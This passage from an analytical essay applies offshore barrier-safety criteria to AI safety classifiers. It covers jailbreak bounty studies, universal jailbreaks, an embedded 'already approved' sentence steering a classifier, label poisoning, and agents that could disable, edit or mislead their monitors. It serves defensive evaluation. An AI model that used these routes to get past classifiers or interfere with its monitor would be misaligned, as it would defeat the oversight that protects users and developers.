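Finally, engineers must not train the classifier on the test items or keep adjusting the threshold until it passes the test. Either would make a good result easier to get than the formula assumes. After retraining, the count restarts at zero, although the operator may be able to reuse the test items if the engineers have not studied them.

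### A hundred attempts

A low miss rate gives less protection when people can try repeatedly. If a classifier misses 1% of violating requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 63%. Someone who sends the same request 100 times to a classifier that always gives identical requests the same verdict has a 1% chance of success, because repeating the request adds nothing. Someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63%. Someone else might read about a successful wording online and get through on the first attempt.

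The same average miss rate can also describe different situations. Every user might have a 1% chance of getting past the classifier on each request, or 1% of users might know a method that always works while everyone else fails. If all users send the same number of requests, both cases average one miss per 100 requests. But in the second case, a small group gets as much harmful help as it wants, which is far more serious if the task needs many answers.

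Repeated failures are not independent offshore either, because a seized valve will fail on every demand until someone repairs it. But that failure affects only one platform, whereas a wording that gets past one company's classifier will get past every copy of it.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) deals with a similar problem in an emergency braking system that uses a learned model to find signs in images. The analysis treats a missed sign as a random event with a fixed probability per image, then calculates how likely the system is to confirm a detection over several images. It also acknowledges that the model is deterministic, so in the worst case it would fail on a whole sequence. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the chance of missing a sign in three consecutive images is 0.1% if the misses are independent, but 10% if the images are so alike that the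 model misses all of them or none.

### The Constitutional Classifiers study

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested how well classifiers resist people trying to get past them. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, placed an input and an output classifier around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

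The researchers used HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the system. About 183 actively took part. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Each participant tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

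An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants submitted 113 reports. None had successful answers to all ten questions, and nine had successful answers to more than six. Under a stricter criterion, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five successful answers, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports combined.

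The focus on universal jailbreaks reflects the problem that one attempt's success can make others more likely to succeed. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps would be about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise that to nearly 100%, because the same method would work at each step. The researchers call the model illustrative, partly because it assumes independence.

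The tested system was too strict for practical use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The study shows what classifiers can achieve when false alarms hardly matter. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 tokens (pieces of text) through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, because the classifier had worked.

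Success also depended strongly on the question. Only four reports had a successful answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. A different set of ten questions would have given a different result, just as a different mix of requests did in the table.

To compare the safeguards, the researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system.

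| Safeguards | Share of sampled attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Language model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| Trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

They then built classifiers for chemical weapons alone, which needed less compute and raised far fewer false alarms. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, these classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Under 5% of 5,681 automated attacks, which differed from those used in training, succeeded against them, compared with 86% without classifiers.

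The two sets of attacks are not comparable, so the rates don't show that the second system was up to ten times less reliable than the first. Most of the prompts in the first set failed even on a model with no safeguards, whereas the researchers had removed such prompts from the second set. If the attacks that beat the first system would also have beaten the unprotected model, that system missed about 3% of the attacks that could have worked (0.5% out of 16%). That is much closer to the second system's "under 5%", although the classifiers and topics still differed.

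The 113 reports included no complete success, but they were not a random sample of future attacks. They came from people who had volunteered in exchange for money, with ten fixed questions and some feedback from the organisers. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.6% on the rate of complete success, but that figure therefore has little meaning outside the programme.

### The 2026 evaluation

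Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, repeated this kind of test on four systems, again at Anthropic. The oldest design had separate input and output classifiers. The next used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. The third added a lightweight classifier that screened all traffic and passed only the suspicious part to the more compute-intensive one. In the final system, the first check used signals from inside the language model.

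The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions used this time.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
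| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system is the most impressive, particularly because it refused only one request in 2,000 in a month of trials on real traffic. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail.

The rates in the table measure how much effort it took to find a serious weakness. They are not miss rates, because the denominator is the number of queries that participants sent, and a query that extracted one harmful answer would not count as a high-risk attack by itself. The rates somewhat resemble the mean time between failures, with attackers' effort in place of running time. However, a pump that fails after 1,736 hours may run for another 1,736 after a repair, while an attacker who has found a weakness can use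 it again at once.

The difference between the systems is also less certain than it appears from the table. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would lead to about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If attacks occurred independently, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The final system may well be better, but a single discovery is not enough to be confident of how much. The uncertainty is probably larger than this calculation implies, because one participant's attempts build on one another. The systems also protected different language models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

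The classifier's measured reliability also depended on who was testing it. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

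The 2025 and 2026 results don't establish that attackers improved, because the classifiers used very different thresholds. The 2025 system refused about 44% of traffic, and the 2025 programme found no universal jailbreaks. The 2026 version of the older design refused 0.073%, and researchers found four universal jailbreaks for it using the half-detail criterion. The change in threshold made some increase in successful attacks likely even if attackers had learned nothing.

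### Reliability by the yardstick

Mean time between failures and λτ/2 have no clear counterpart for misses, because an unchanged model does not become more likely to miss an item the longer it runs.

The other offshore definition, how likely the barrier is to perform on demand, can be adapted to classifiers. The miss rate measures the same property for a working classifier, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second if the operator can obtain enough correctly labelled violating items. This is realistic for common violations such as insults but very difficult for rare ones, where the operator may have to rely on invented test items and people paid to attack the classifier.

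A measured miss rate applies only while the items people send resemble the test items, so an operator that wants to rely on it next year needs evidence about next year's inputs. A useful standard would state the miss rate with its upper bound, the number and source of the test items, the model version and threshold, and the date. It would also require a new test after retraining or a clear change in the traffic.

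Results from paid attackers should appear separately from the ordinary miss rate, because they describe chosen inputs and a particular group of people. An operator could then use the ordinary miss rate to estimate how many violations will get through in a normal month, but should not use it to predict what a determined attacker will achieve. Resistance to deliberate attack may belong under survivability instead.

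## Whether the classifier works through the accident (survivability)

Offshore operators set survivability requirements only for barriers that have to work once an accident has begun, such as firewater pumps and lifeboats. A procedure for filling a tank needs no such requirement, because it has no further use once the tank bursts.

A survivability requirement states a load and a time. For the temporary refuge in NOPSEMA's example, the load is an uncontrolled gas release that may ignite outside the walls, and the time is one hour. An engineer who knew only the time could not work out how much fire protection the walls need.

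### How a survivability study works

The first explosion on Piper Alpha disabled the main power supply and the control room, and Cullen saw a need to review whether emergency systems could withstand severe accident conditions. Australian operators now do this in an "emergency systems survivability analysis", which NOPSEMA's *Supporting safety studies* (2025) describes.

The analysts start with the major accidents in the risk assessment and work out what each would do to the emergency systems. If the operator expects sprinklers to contain a fire, the sprinklers and the pump that supplies their water have to withstand that fire for as long as the crew needs them. The analysts check whether each component fails safe and whether it has a spare. They then look for extra protection, especially for components that don't fail safe and have no spare.

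One review in the guidance covered the cables of a process control system, which carry the signals that shut the valves. The cables failed safe, had back-ups and a coating that could withstand the expected fires. The operator still routed them where the facility's structure would shield them from falling objects, because this was reasonably practicable.

The loads can be specific. In another of NOPSEMA's examples, an escape route counts as impaired when the heat exceeds 4 kilowatts per square metre or hydrogen sulphide exceeds 15 parts per million. It also counts as impaired when people can see less than five metres on a route with stairs, or two metres elsewhere.

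In Norway, survivability is part of a broader property, robustness, which also covers situations "somewhat different from the intended circumstances". The PSA wants barriers to have margins for changed assumptions, because nobody can identify every future accident or predict how one will develop. Operators also need to know when a barrier probably won't work. For example, bad weather can stop a crew from launching a rescue boat.

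### The Christchurch uploads

A fire can destroy the pump that supplies the water to fight it. The equivalent for a classifier is less obvious, since a violent video does not damage the server that scores it. The candidates are a surge of uploads after an attack, an infrastructure failure, an input designed to mislead the classifier, and an AI agent that can interfere with its own monitor.

The best-documented surge began on 15 March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), written by a Facebook vice-president, states that the broadcast drew fewer than 200 views. The first report came 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted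 a link to a copy.

Facebook's automated detection did not flag the broadcast. Rosen explained that such events are too rare to provide many training examples, and that the footage resembles livestreamed video games. If the system had flagged thousands of games, reviewers might have missed the real attack among them. Failing to flag the broadcast was an ordinary miss, so it counts against reliability. Survivability became the issue once people began uploading copies.

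Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, an average of 17 a second. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and removed about 300,000 after people had posted them. Facebook probably caught most of them by matching rather than with a classifier. The company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) explains that it had made a hash of the original, a digital fingerprint that lets software find visually similar files.

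The matching system evidently kept running under this load, but about one in five of the copies that Facebook found had already got past the upload check. The true share was higher, because copies that nobody found had also got past it.

Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people kept editing the video to defeat detection. Others filmed a television or recorded their own screen, and websites re-cut the footage. Facebook responded with experimental audio matching, which could recognise a video by its soundtrack when the picture had changed too much. The deliberate edits were attacks on the system, but a copy filmed with a phone is a good example of PSA's "somewhat different" situation, and a robust matching system should recognise it.

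YouTube had a different problem, the rate of uploads. In KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Neal Mohan, who then held that post, said that copies of the video arrived at about one a second at times in the first few hours, and that the company removed tens of thousands. YouTube's software normally flagged a video and a person then decided what to do. If each decision took two minutes, one upload a second would keep 120 reviewers constantly busy, even with no false alarms.

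A few hours into the incident, YouTube began removing everything its software flagged, without human review. Mohan said the company understood that this would also remove legitimate news reports, whose publishers could appeal. YouTube also turned off the option to search for recent uploads. Three days after the attack, neither human review nor the search option was back, according to Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019).

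In PSA's terms, the technical element of YouTube's barrier survived the surge, but the organisational element did not. The company kept the barrier working by accepting more false alarms. That may well have been the right choice, but the company made it in the middle of the emergency. A performance standard could specify in advance who may suspend human review, for which content and for how long.

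### Surges since 2019

In May 2019, after the Christchurch attack, Facebook announced a 30-day ban from its Live feature for a first offence (MIT Technology Review, 2019). It also retrained its detection system on police body-camera footage, military videos and simulated shootings. According to internal documents described by Gizmodo, this cut the time needed to flag a livestreamed shooting from about five minutes to about 12 seconds.

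Fast detection helps only if the next step works too. In August 2026, TikTok's automated system flagged a self-harm livestream within minutes and referred it to human moderators. A "moderator error" then delayed removal, and the stream stayed up for at least 30 minutes, according to the company's account in *TikTok faces backlash for taking down Perez Hilton's video* (Brohi, 2026).

Technology companies also respond to attacks together through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). When its board declares an incident over footage that an attacker made, members can add hashes of the footage to a shared database so that other members can find copies. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten such incidents between January and 10 November 2026, six of them between 14 September and 21 October. An operator can therefore treat a surge as a foreseeable load.

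Its duration is harder to specify. GIFCT opened an incident for an attack in Bistrița, Romania, on 19 October 2026 and closed it the next day, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). But copies can circulate for much longer. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* documented edited clips of the Christchurch video still on Facebook a year after the attack. The refuge has to last until people can leave it, but a video has no comparable end point. A standard could set one requirement for the first 48 hours and another for the following months.

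The footage may also come from outside the platform that has to block it. The gunmen who killed three people at a San Diego mosque in May 2026 streamed the attack on a private Signal call. Someone watching through Discord recorded it, and the recording later spread online, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. A classifier for public livestreams would have had no broadcast to stop, so protection depended on recognising copies of the recording.

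For the earlier system with a million requests a day, or about 12 a second, a surge requirement might read as follows:

- At ten times normal traffic for 48 hours, 99.9% of items receive a verdict within one second.
- A new hash takes effect everywhere within 15 minutes.
- The system recognises at least 95% of copies that testers have cropped, re-recorded or filmed from a screen.

The operator can test all three by replaying stored traffic and making altered copies of a harmless video. During a real incident, it can also record the time taken to act on content and the number of items sent to human moderators, as GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) suggests.

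### When the infrastructure fails

Survivability applies only when the event that creates the demand on the classifier also damages it. An ordinary server outage counts against availability instead. An earthquake could cut the power to a data centre and set off a wave of false rescue appeals. Attackers could flood the servers with junk requests before posting what they want people to see.

The offshore method applies here almost unchanged. Engineers can identify the components the classifier needs, such as the network connection, the threshold file and the hash database. They can then check which of these the accident could disable, whether the system fails closed without them and whether there is a spare.

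A spare that is enough on a normal day may not be enough in a surge. Suppose a company runs its classifier in two data centres, each able to score 20 requests a second. At the normal rate of 12 a second, either centre could handle the traffic alone. At 36 a second the company needs both, and if it loses one, 16 of every 36 requests will get no verdict in time. The company should therefore test by disconnecting one centre during simulated peak traffic.

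### Input that acts on the barrier

Heat from a fire acts on the barrier as well as on the people behind it, and harmful text can act on a classifier in a similar way. A classifier that reads a written policy also has to read the content it is judging, which might include a sentence claiming that a reviewer has already approved the content. If the classifier treats that sentence as an instruction, the harmful content has altered the process meant to stop it.

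The similarity has limits. A fire that breaks through a wall leaves a hole in it, whereas this trick affects one verdict and does not change how the classifier scores the next item.

Some inputs cause lasting damage. A malformed file might crash the server. If an operator retrains its model on user reports, a coordinated group could corrupt the new model by reporting harmless posts and appealing against correct removals. Survivability describes these cases well, and conventional measures such as isolating malformed files and checking the source of training labels offer some protection.

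### Agents and their monitors

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Developers may use a safety classifier to monitor those actions. If the agent has access to the computer that runs the classifier, it might change the classifier's threshold, shut it down or delete its log. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to escape oversight. For example, an agent told to free up memory might shut down the classifier because it uses a lot of memory.

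Of the four candidates, this is the closest to a fire reaching a firewater pump, and the first remedy is similar. Offshore engineers separate the pump from the likely fire with distance or a wall. A developer can run the monitor on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot use, and send it a copy of the log that the agent cannot edit. A second system can check every few seconds that the monitor is still running and suspend the agent if it is not.

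The monitor has to keep working until somebody can stop the agent. In the July 2026 tests at AISI, stopping the agent took up to an hour after the alert. A developer with the same response time would need a monitor that keeps working for at least an hour after its first warning.

Separating the monitor from the agent does not protect what the monitor reads. If the monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning, the agent can influence the verdict without touching the monitor's software. Misleading reasoning is closer to the disguised request than to the fire, and a test of access permissions would not detect it. OpenAI issued a statement in September 2026 on how well people can monitor its model GPT-6 Astra, so at least one developer treats monitorability as a practical question for a current model.

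### Where resistance to attack belongs

People try to evade classifiers, so a performance standard needs to specify how well a classifier must resist these attempts. This requirement could plausibly go under functionality, reliability or survivability.

The case for treating disguised requests as a matter of functionality is that a request for a nerve agent recipe still violates the policy when it is written as a poem, so the classifier must detect it. Without this requirement, a classifier could meet its standard by catching only people who don't try to hide what they want. Testing is also fairly easy, because the standard can list known disguises, such as misspellings, translations and coded text, and testers can try each one. But passing these tests is weak evidence that the classifier will catch a disguise nobody has invented yet.

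There is also a good case for assessing disguised requests under reliability, because each one is a demand on the classifier like any other, and researchers already report the results of paid attacks as rates. But those rates do not predict how successful an attacker who learns from each refusal will be.

Survivability suits a sustained attack better because it includes time. A determined attacker may need days to find a method that works, and the operator can use those days to notice the attempts and close the account. PSA's principle of balanced security likewise compares the intruder's delay with the guards' response time. An operator that knows how long its classifier can withstand an attack can decide how quickly its investigators must act.

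A serious objection is that an adaptive attacker has no equivalent of a design load, the heat and duration of fire that engineers expect a barrier to withstand. Fuel limits a fire, and a thicker wall does not make it hotter, but an attacker who meets a better classifier can try a new method, recruit help or buy better tools. An operator therefore cannot show that a classifier will survive attacks in general, just as an engineer cannot show that a wall will survive every possible explosion.

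### An attacker budget as the design load

One reply is to state how much attack the classifier must withstand, in terms of the attackers' hours, skill and access. Offshore security already works in much the same way. PSA's break-in example specifies who the intruders are and calls for both a robust baseline and extra measures when the threat level is raised.

The classifier column in this table is an invented example.

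| | Temporary refuge | Supply base | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | A gas release that may ignite | Three intruders with limited knowledge and high motivation | Ten people with experience of attacking language models, using ordinary accounts and automated tools |
| Time | One hour | Longer than the guards need to respond | 100 hours each |
| Failure | The refuge loses its integrity | The intruders place explosives in the basket | One method obtains detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions |

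The reply answers part of the objection. Engineers also have to choose a design load, and a fire worse than the one they chose may still happen. PSA notes that a structure must withstand a collision with a vessel up to a certain size and speed, which leaves out larger or faster ones. A stated budget likewise gives testers something definite to check.

A successful test proves less than it seems to, however. Suppose ten people spend 1,000 hours in total and find nothing. If discoveries came at a constant rate, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.003 discoveries per hour on that rate, with 95% confidence. The chance that the classifier holds out against one similar attacker for *B* hours would then be:

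chance of holding out ≥ e^(−0.003*B*)

For 100 hours, the chance is at least 74%. To show a chance of 99%, the company would need about 30,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks. It could more easily shorten the time the attacker has. If investigators closed the account after 20 hours, the same test would support a chance of at least 94%, provided the attacker could not continue from another account.

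The constant rate is doubtful because people learn as they go. A discovery may be more likely after 200 hours than after two, and 100 separate beginners with ten hours each are not equivalent to one expert with 1,000. The budget should therefore include how the hours are divided among the attackers.

Budgets also go out of date. NOPSEMA gives the example of lifeboats, whose capacity an international code bases on an average body mass of 75 or 82.5 kilograms, depending on when the boat was built. If the people on a facility average 90 kilograms, the operator has to recalculate, and a boat for 50 people at 75 kilograms has room for only 41. Similarly, 100 hours of work with this year's automated tools may achieve what took 1,000 hours last year, so an operator would need to review the budget whenever the tools improve.

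The hardest problem arises after the classifier fails. The attacker budget applies only until the first success, because anyone who reads about the successful method can repeat it with almost no budget. After that, the relevant requirement is how quickly the operator must learn of the method and block it. The refuge's one-hour requirement includes nothing equivalent.

Resistance to attack is best divided into three parts. Known disguises belong under functionality, where testers can check them one by one. Disguised requests that turn up in ordinary traffic belong in the miss rate. Resistance to someone who is still looking for a way past the classifier belongs under survivability, with a stated budget. An operator that has not stated a budget cannot meaningfully claim to meet this last requirement.

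### Survivability by the yardstick

Survivability carries over clearly to surges and infrastructure failures. The operator can state a load and a duration, test the system under them, and expect it to keep giving verdicts in a real event of that size. But the operator cannot assume that the verdicts will be as accurate as usual, because the content may change along with the volume, as it did at Christchurch.

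It is less certain that the criterion applies to agents. Testers can check whether a monitor keeps working when an agent has particular permissions, which meets the first two conditions. The third is less well met, because a capable agent might find a route the testers did not think of, whereas a fire cannot plan a route around the protection.

The offshore survivability criterion carries over to classifiers only in changed form, as resistance to deliberate attack. If the criterion specifies the attackers' skill, tools and time, it addresses the same question as it does offshore, and paid attackers can test it. The result supports a conclusion about people with similar skill, tools and time who do not yet know a working method. An engineer can expect a fire-tested wall to withstand the same fire on another platform, but the publication of one working attack can immediately invalidate a classifier's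 latest test result.

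## Whether barriers fail together (independence)

Operators install several barriers against the same accident because any one may fail. The bow tie for the video platform has three barriers before the event: matching against known material, the upload classifier and human review. Their combined protection depends on how often they fail on the same videos.

NOPSEMA's dependency criterion covers both a barrier's reliance on other systems and common cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more barriers fail. An operator that overlooks common causes may overestimate its protection.

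### Three common causes

NOPSEMA gives three examples of how an oil storage tank's control and shutdown systems could fail together. Both systems could use the same type of level sensor, so one design fault could give both systems a wrong level reading. A technician who tests all the safety systems could calibrate every one incorrectly. A single power supply that feeds both systems could fail.

Two classifiers can share similar weaknesses.

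| Shared on the tank | Shared by two classifiers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sensor | Base model | Both misread a dialect that the base model handles badly |
| Technician | Training data or policy text | Both learn the same mistake |
| Power supply | Hosting | One outage stops both |

Two classifiers built from different base models, the general language models that engineers train further, can still learn from the same material. For the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues trained both the input and the output classifier on data generated from a written constitution. If such a constitution leaves out a dangerous technique, neither classifier is likely to learn to block it.

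Shared hosting is the easiest of the three to find, because engineers can disconnect components one at a time and see what stops. These tests should include the software that passes text to the classifiers and acts on their flags. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifiers were.

A long list of barriers can hide a shared weakness. In another of NOPSEMA's examples, five layers of protection guard a vessel against excessive pressure. The pump is too weak to overpressure the vessel, but someone could overfill it, and the pressure would then rise as the contents expanded on a hot day. The controls that matter then are process monitoring and the filling procedure, which rely on one level indicator and a worker who may get distracted. The solution was a device that stops the pump when the level is too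 high.

Organisational causes of joint failure are harder to find. In *Towards a holistic approach for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, Øien, Hauge and colleagues (2015) write that layered protection assumes barriers are independent, which may be difficult to verify in practice. Drawing on accidents such as the 2010 Macondo blowout, which killed 11 people, they warn that groupthink or a habit of treating warnings as normal can weaken several barriers at once. Industry participants at a workshop told them that proving independence was "very challenging". At an AI company, a manager under pressure to reduce complaints could weaken every classifier in the same week by raising their thresholds.

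### The joint miss rate

Suppose two classifiers score every item and either can block it. One misses 10% of violating items and the other misses 5%. An item gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 10% × 5% = 0.5% of violating items.

If the misses are correlated, the calculation needs a second term:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

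Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5%, which is five times the rate for independent classifiers. The better classifier misses only 5% of all violating items, but about a quarter of those the other one missed.

The weaker classifier is still useful, since adding it halves the miss rate from 5% to 2.5%. It would add nothing if it missed every item that the better classifier missed. With these two miss rates, the correlation would then be about 0.69, the highest possible value. A correlation that looks moderate may therefore mean that a second classifier catches almost none of what the first misses.

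Some systems require both classifiers to flag an item. For example, OpenAI's small classifier passes only suspicious content to Safety Reasoner, so Safety Reasoner never checks what the small one misses. The system's miss rate is the sum of the two classifiers' miss rates, *p*₁ + *p*₂, minus the rate at which both miss the same item.

| Arrangement | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
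|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier can block | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Both must flag the item | 14.5% | 12.5% | 10% |

When two classifiers must both flag an item for the system to act on it, a miss by either one lets the item through. For given miss rates, the system therefore misses fewer items when the classifiers' misses overlap. An operator needs to know how the classifiers' decisions are combined before deciding whether they should be independent.

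### Hard items

Classifiers can miss the same items even if they share no data, staff or servers. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, which concerns separately written versions of a program. In their model, an input's difficulty is the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. Two versions fail independently on any given input, but both are more likely to fail on the difficult ones.

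Suppose that 90% of violating items are easy, and a newly built classifier has a 1% chance of missing each of them. The other 10% are hard, with a 91% chance of a miss. For two separately built classifiers, the average rates are:

- miss rate of each classifier = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10%
- joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%

Multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%. The second classifier catches almost all the easy items that the first one misses, but there are few of those. In general, the joint miss rate in this model is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The classifiers are independent overall only if every item is equally difficult.

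*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case of shared difficulty, in which all 37 language models tested gave wrong answers to the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. If each model had an independent 50% chance of being wrong on every question, all 37 would fail together less than once in 100 billion questions. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the 160. Classifier tests have the same problem, because a harmless item mislabelled as violating will look like a joint miss.

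Operators can reduce the overlap by choosing methods that have difficulty with different items. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this case in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. For example, violent footage that resembles a video game is hard for a classifier to identify, but matching can easily recognise an exact copy of it. Matching cannot recognise a new video, though the classifier may identify it easily.

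### The beta factor

Offshore engineers often allow for common causes with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. Suppose a pipe has two shutdown valves like the one in the earlier example, and either can stop the flow. Then:

probability that both fail on demand ≈ βλτ/2 + ((1 − β)λτ)²/3

With no common causes, the probability that both valves fail is about 1 in 39,000. If 5% of failures have a shared cause (a β of 5%), it rises to about 1 in 4,100, and those failures account for about 90% of it. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from design features, such as how well the components are separated.

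The beta factor suits failures that disable two classifiers at once, such as a power cut or a faulty configuration file, but not misses, because how much they overlap depends on what people send. In the example with easy and hard items, β would have to be about 83% to give the right joint miss rate. If hard items fell from 10% to 1% of violations, each classifier would miss 1.9%, both would miss 0.84%, and β would have to be about 44%. A checklist about the classifiers' design could not predict this drop, because neither classifier would have changed.

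The simplest version of the beta factor also assumes that a shared cause disables every component. On that assumption, adding a third classifier would barely lower an 8.3% joint miss rate. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, it would lower the rate to 7.5%, because the third classifier would catch a few hard items that the first two missed.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Some engineers proposed making software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a vote. This would make the system very reliable if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

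Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million randomly generated inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave correct results on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

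In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults behind these failures. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. Classifiers built by two teams with different methods could likewise misclassify the same posts for different reasons.

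The experiment shows that writing programs separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities. A second version may still be useful, since in most cases where one program failed, at least one other did not. Classifier teams that start from the same base model or training data may be less independent than the students were.

### Correlated errors between language models

An operator might try to avoid shared weaknesses by building classifiers on models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other,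 with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. On the larger leaderboard, each factor raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as a correlation between classifier misses. A classifier that can only answer "violating" or "harmless" has one possible wrong answer for each item, so two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. An operator needs to know how often both classifiers are wrong on the same item.

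*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The measure can also be applied to yes-or-no decisions. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, although the researchers call this analysis preliminary.

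Both studies used exam-style questions and models that are now old. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern among 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

A safety system can block an item when any classifier flags it, instead of taking a vote, but then every classifier's false alarms block harmless items. If 15 classifiers each had a false alarm rate of 0.1% and never flagged the same harmless item, together they would flag 1.5% of harmless items. In the system with a million requests a day, that would be about 15,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000. Overlap between the false alarms would reduce that total.

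### Measurements on stacked safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, directly measured safeguards failing together. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight language model from 2023. The seven included one separate classifier, filters for unusual text, probes that read the model's internal signals, and an added instruction that encouraged refusal. For each safeguard, they ran a separate automated search for wordings that would get harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests.

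The separate classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, 3% with the classifier alone, and between 65% and 75% with any one of the other six safeguards.

Among those six, the average correlation between successful attacks on two safeguards was 0.585. Two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, so most of the overlap seems to come from the requests rather than from a weakness the safeguards share. The model answered some requests much more readily than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for these differences, the average correlation between safeguards fell by 71%, to 0.17. On another model that refused more often, it fell by only 34%.

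These results support Eckhardt and Lee's basic point about difficulty, although "difficult" means something slightly different here because an attack has to both get past the safeguard and persuade the model to answer.

The researchers also ran all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. A performance standard that reported the correlation without the miss rates would make the pairing look like the problem, when each safeguard was ineffective on its own against these prompts.

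Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards in combination. Based on the separate attacks, 47% of attacks were expected to succeed against the six weaker safeguards together, but 57% did, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. The full set of seven let through 2.3% of attacks, too close to the separate classifier's 3% to show any benefit from the other six.

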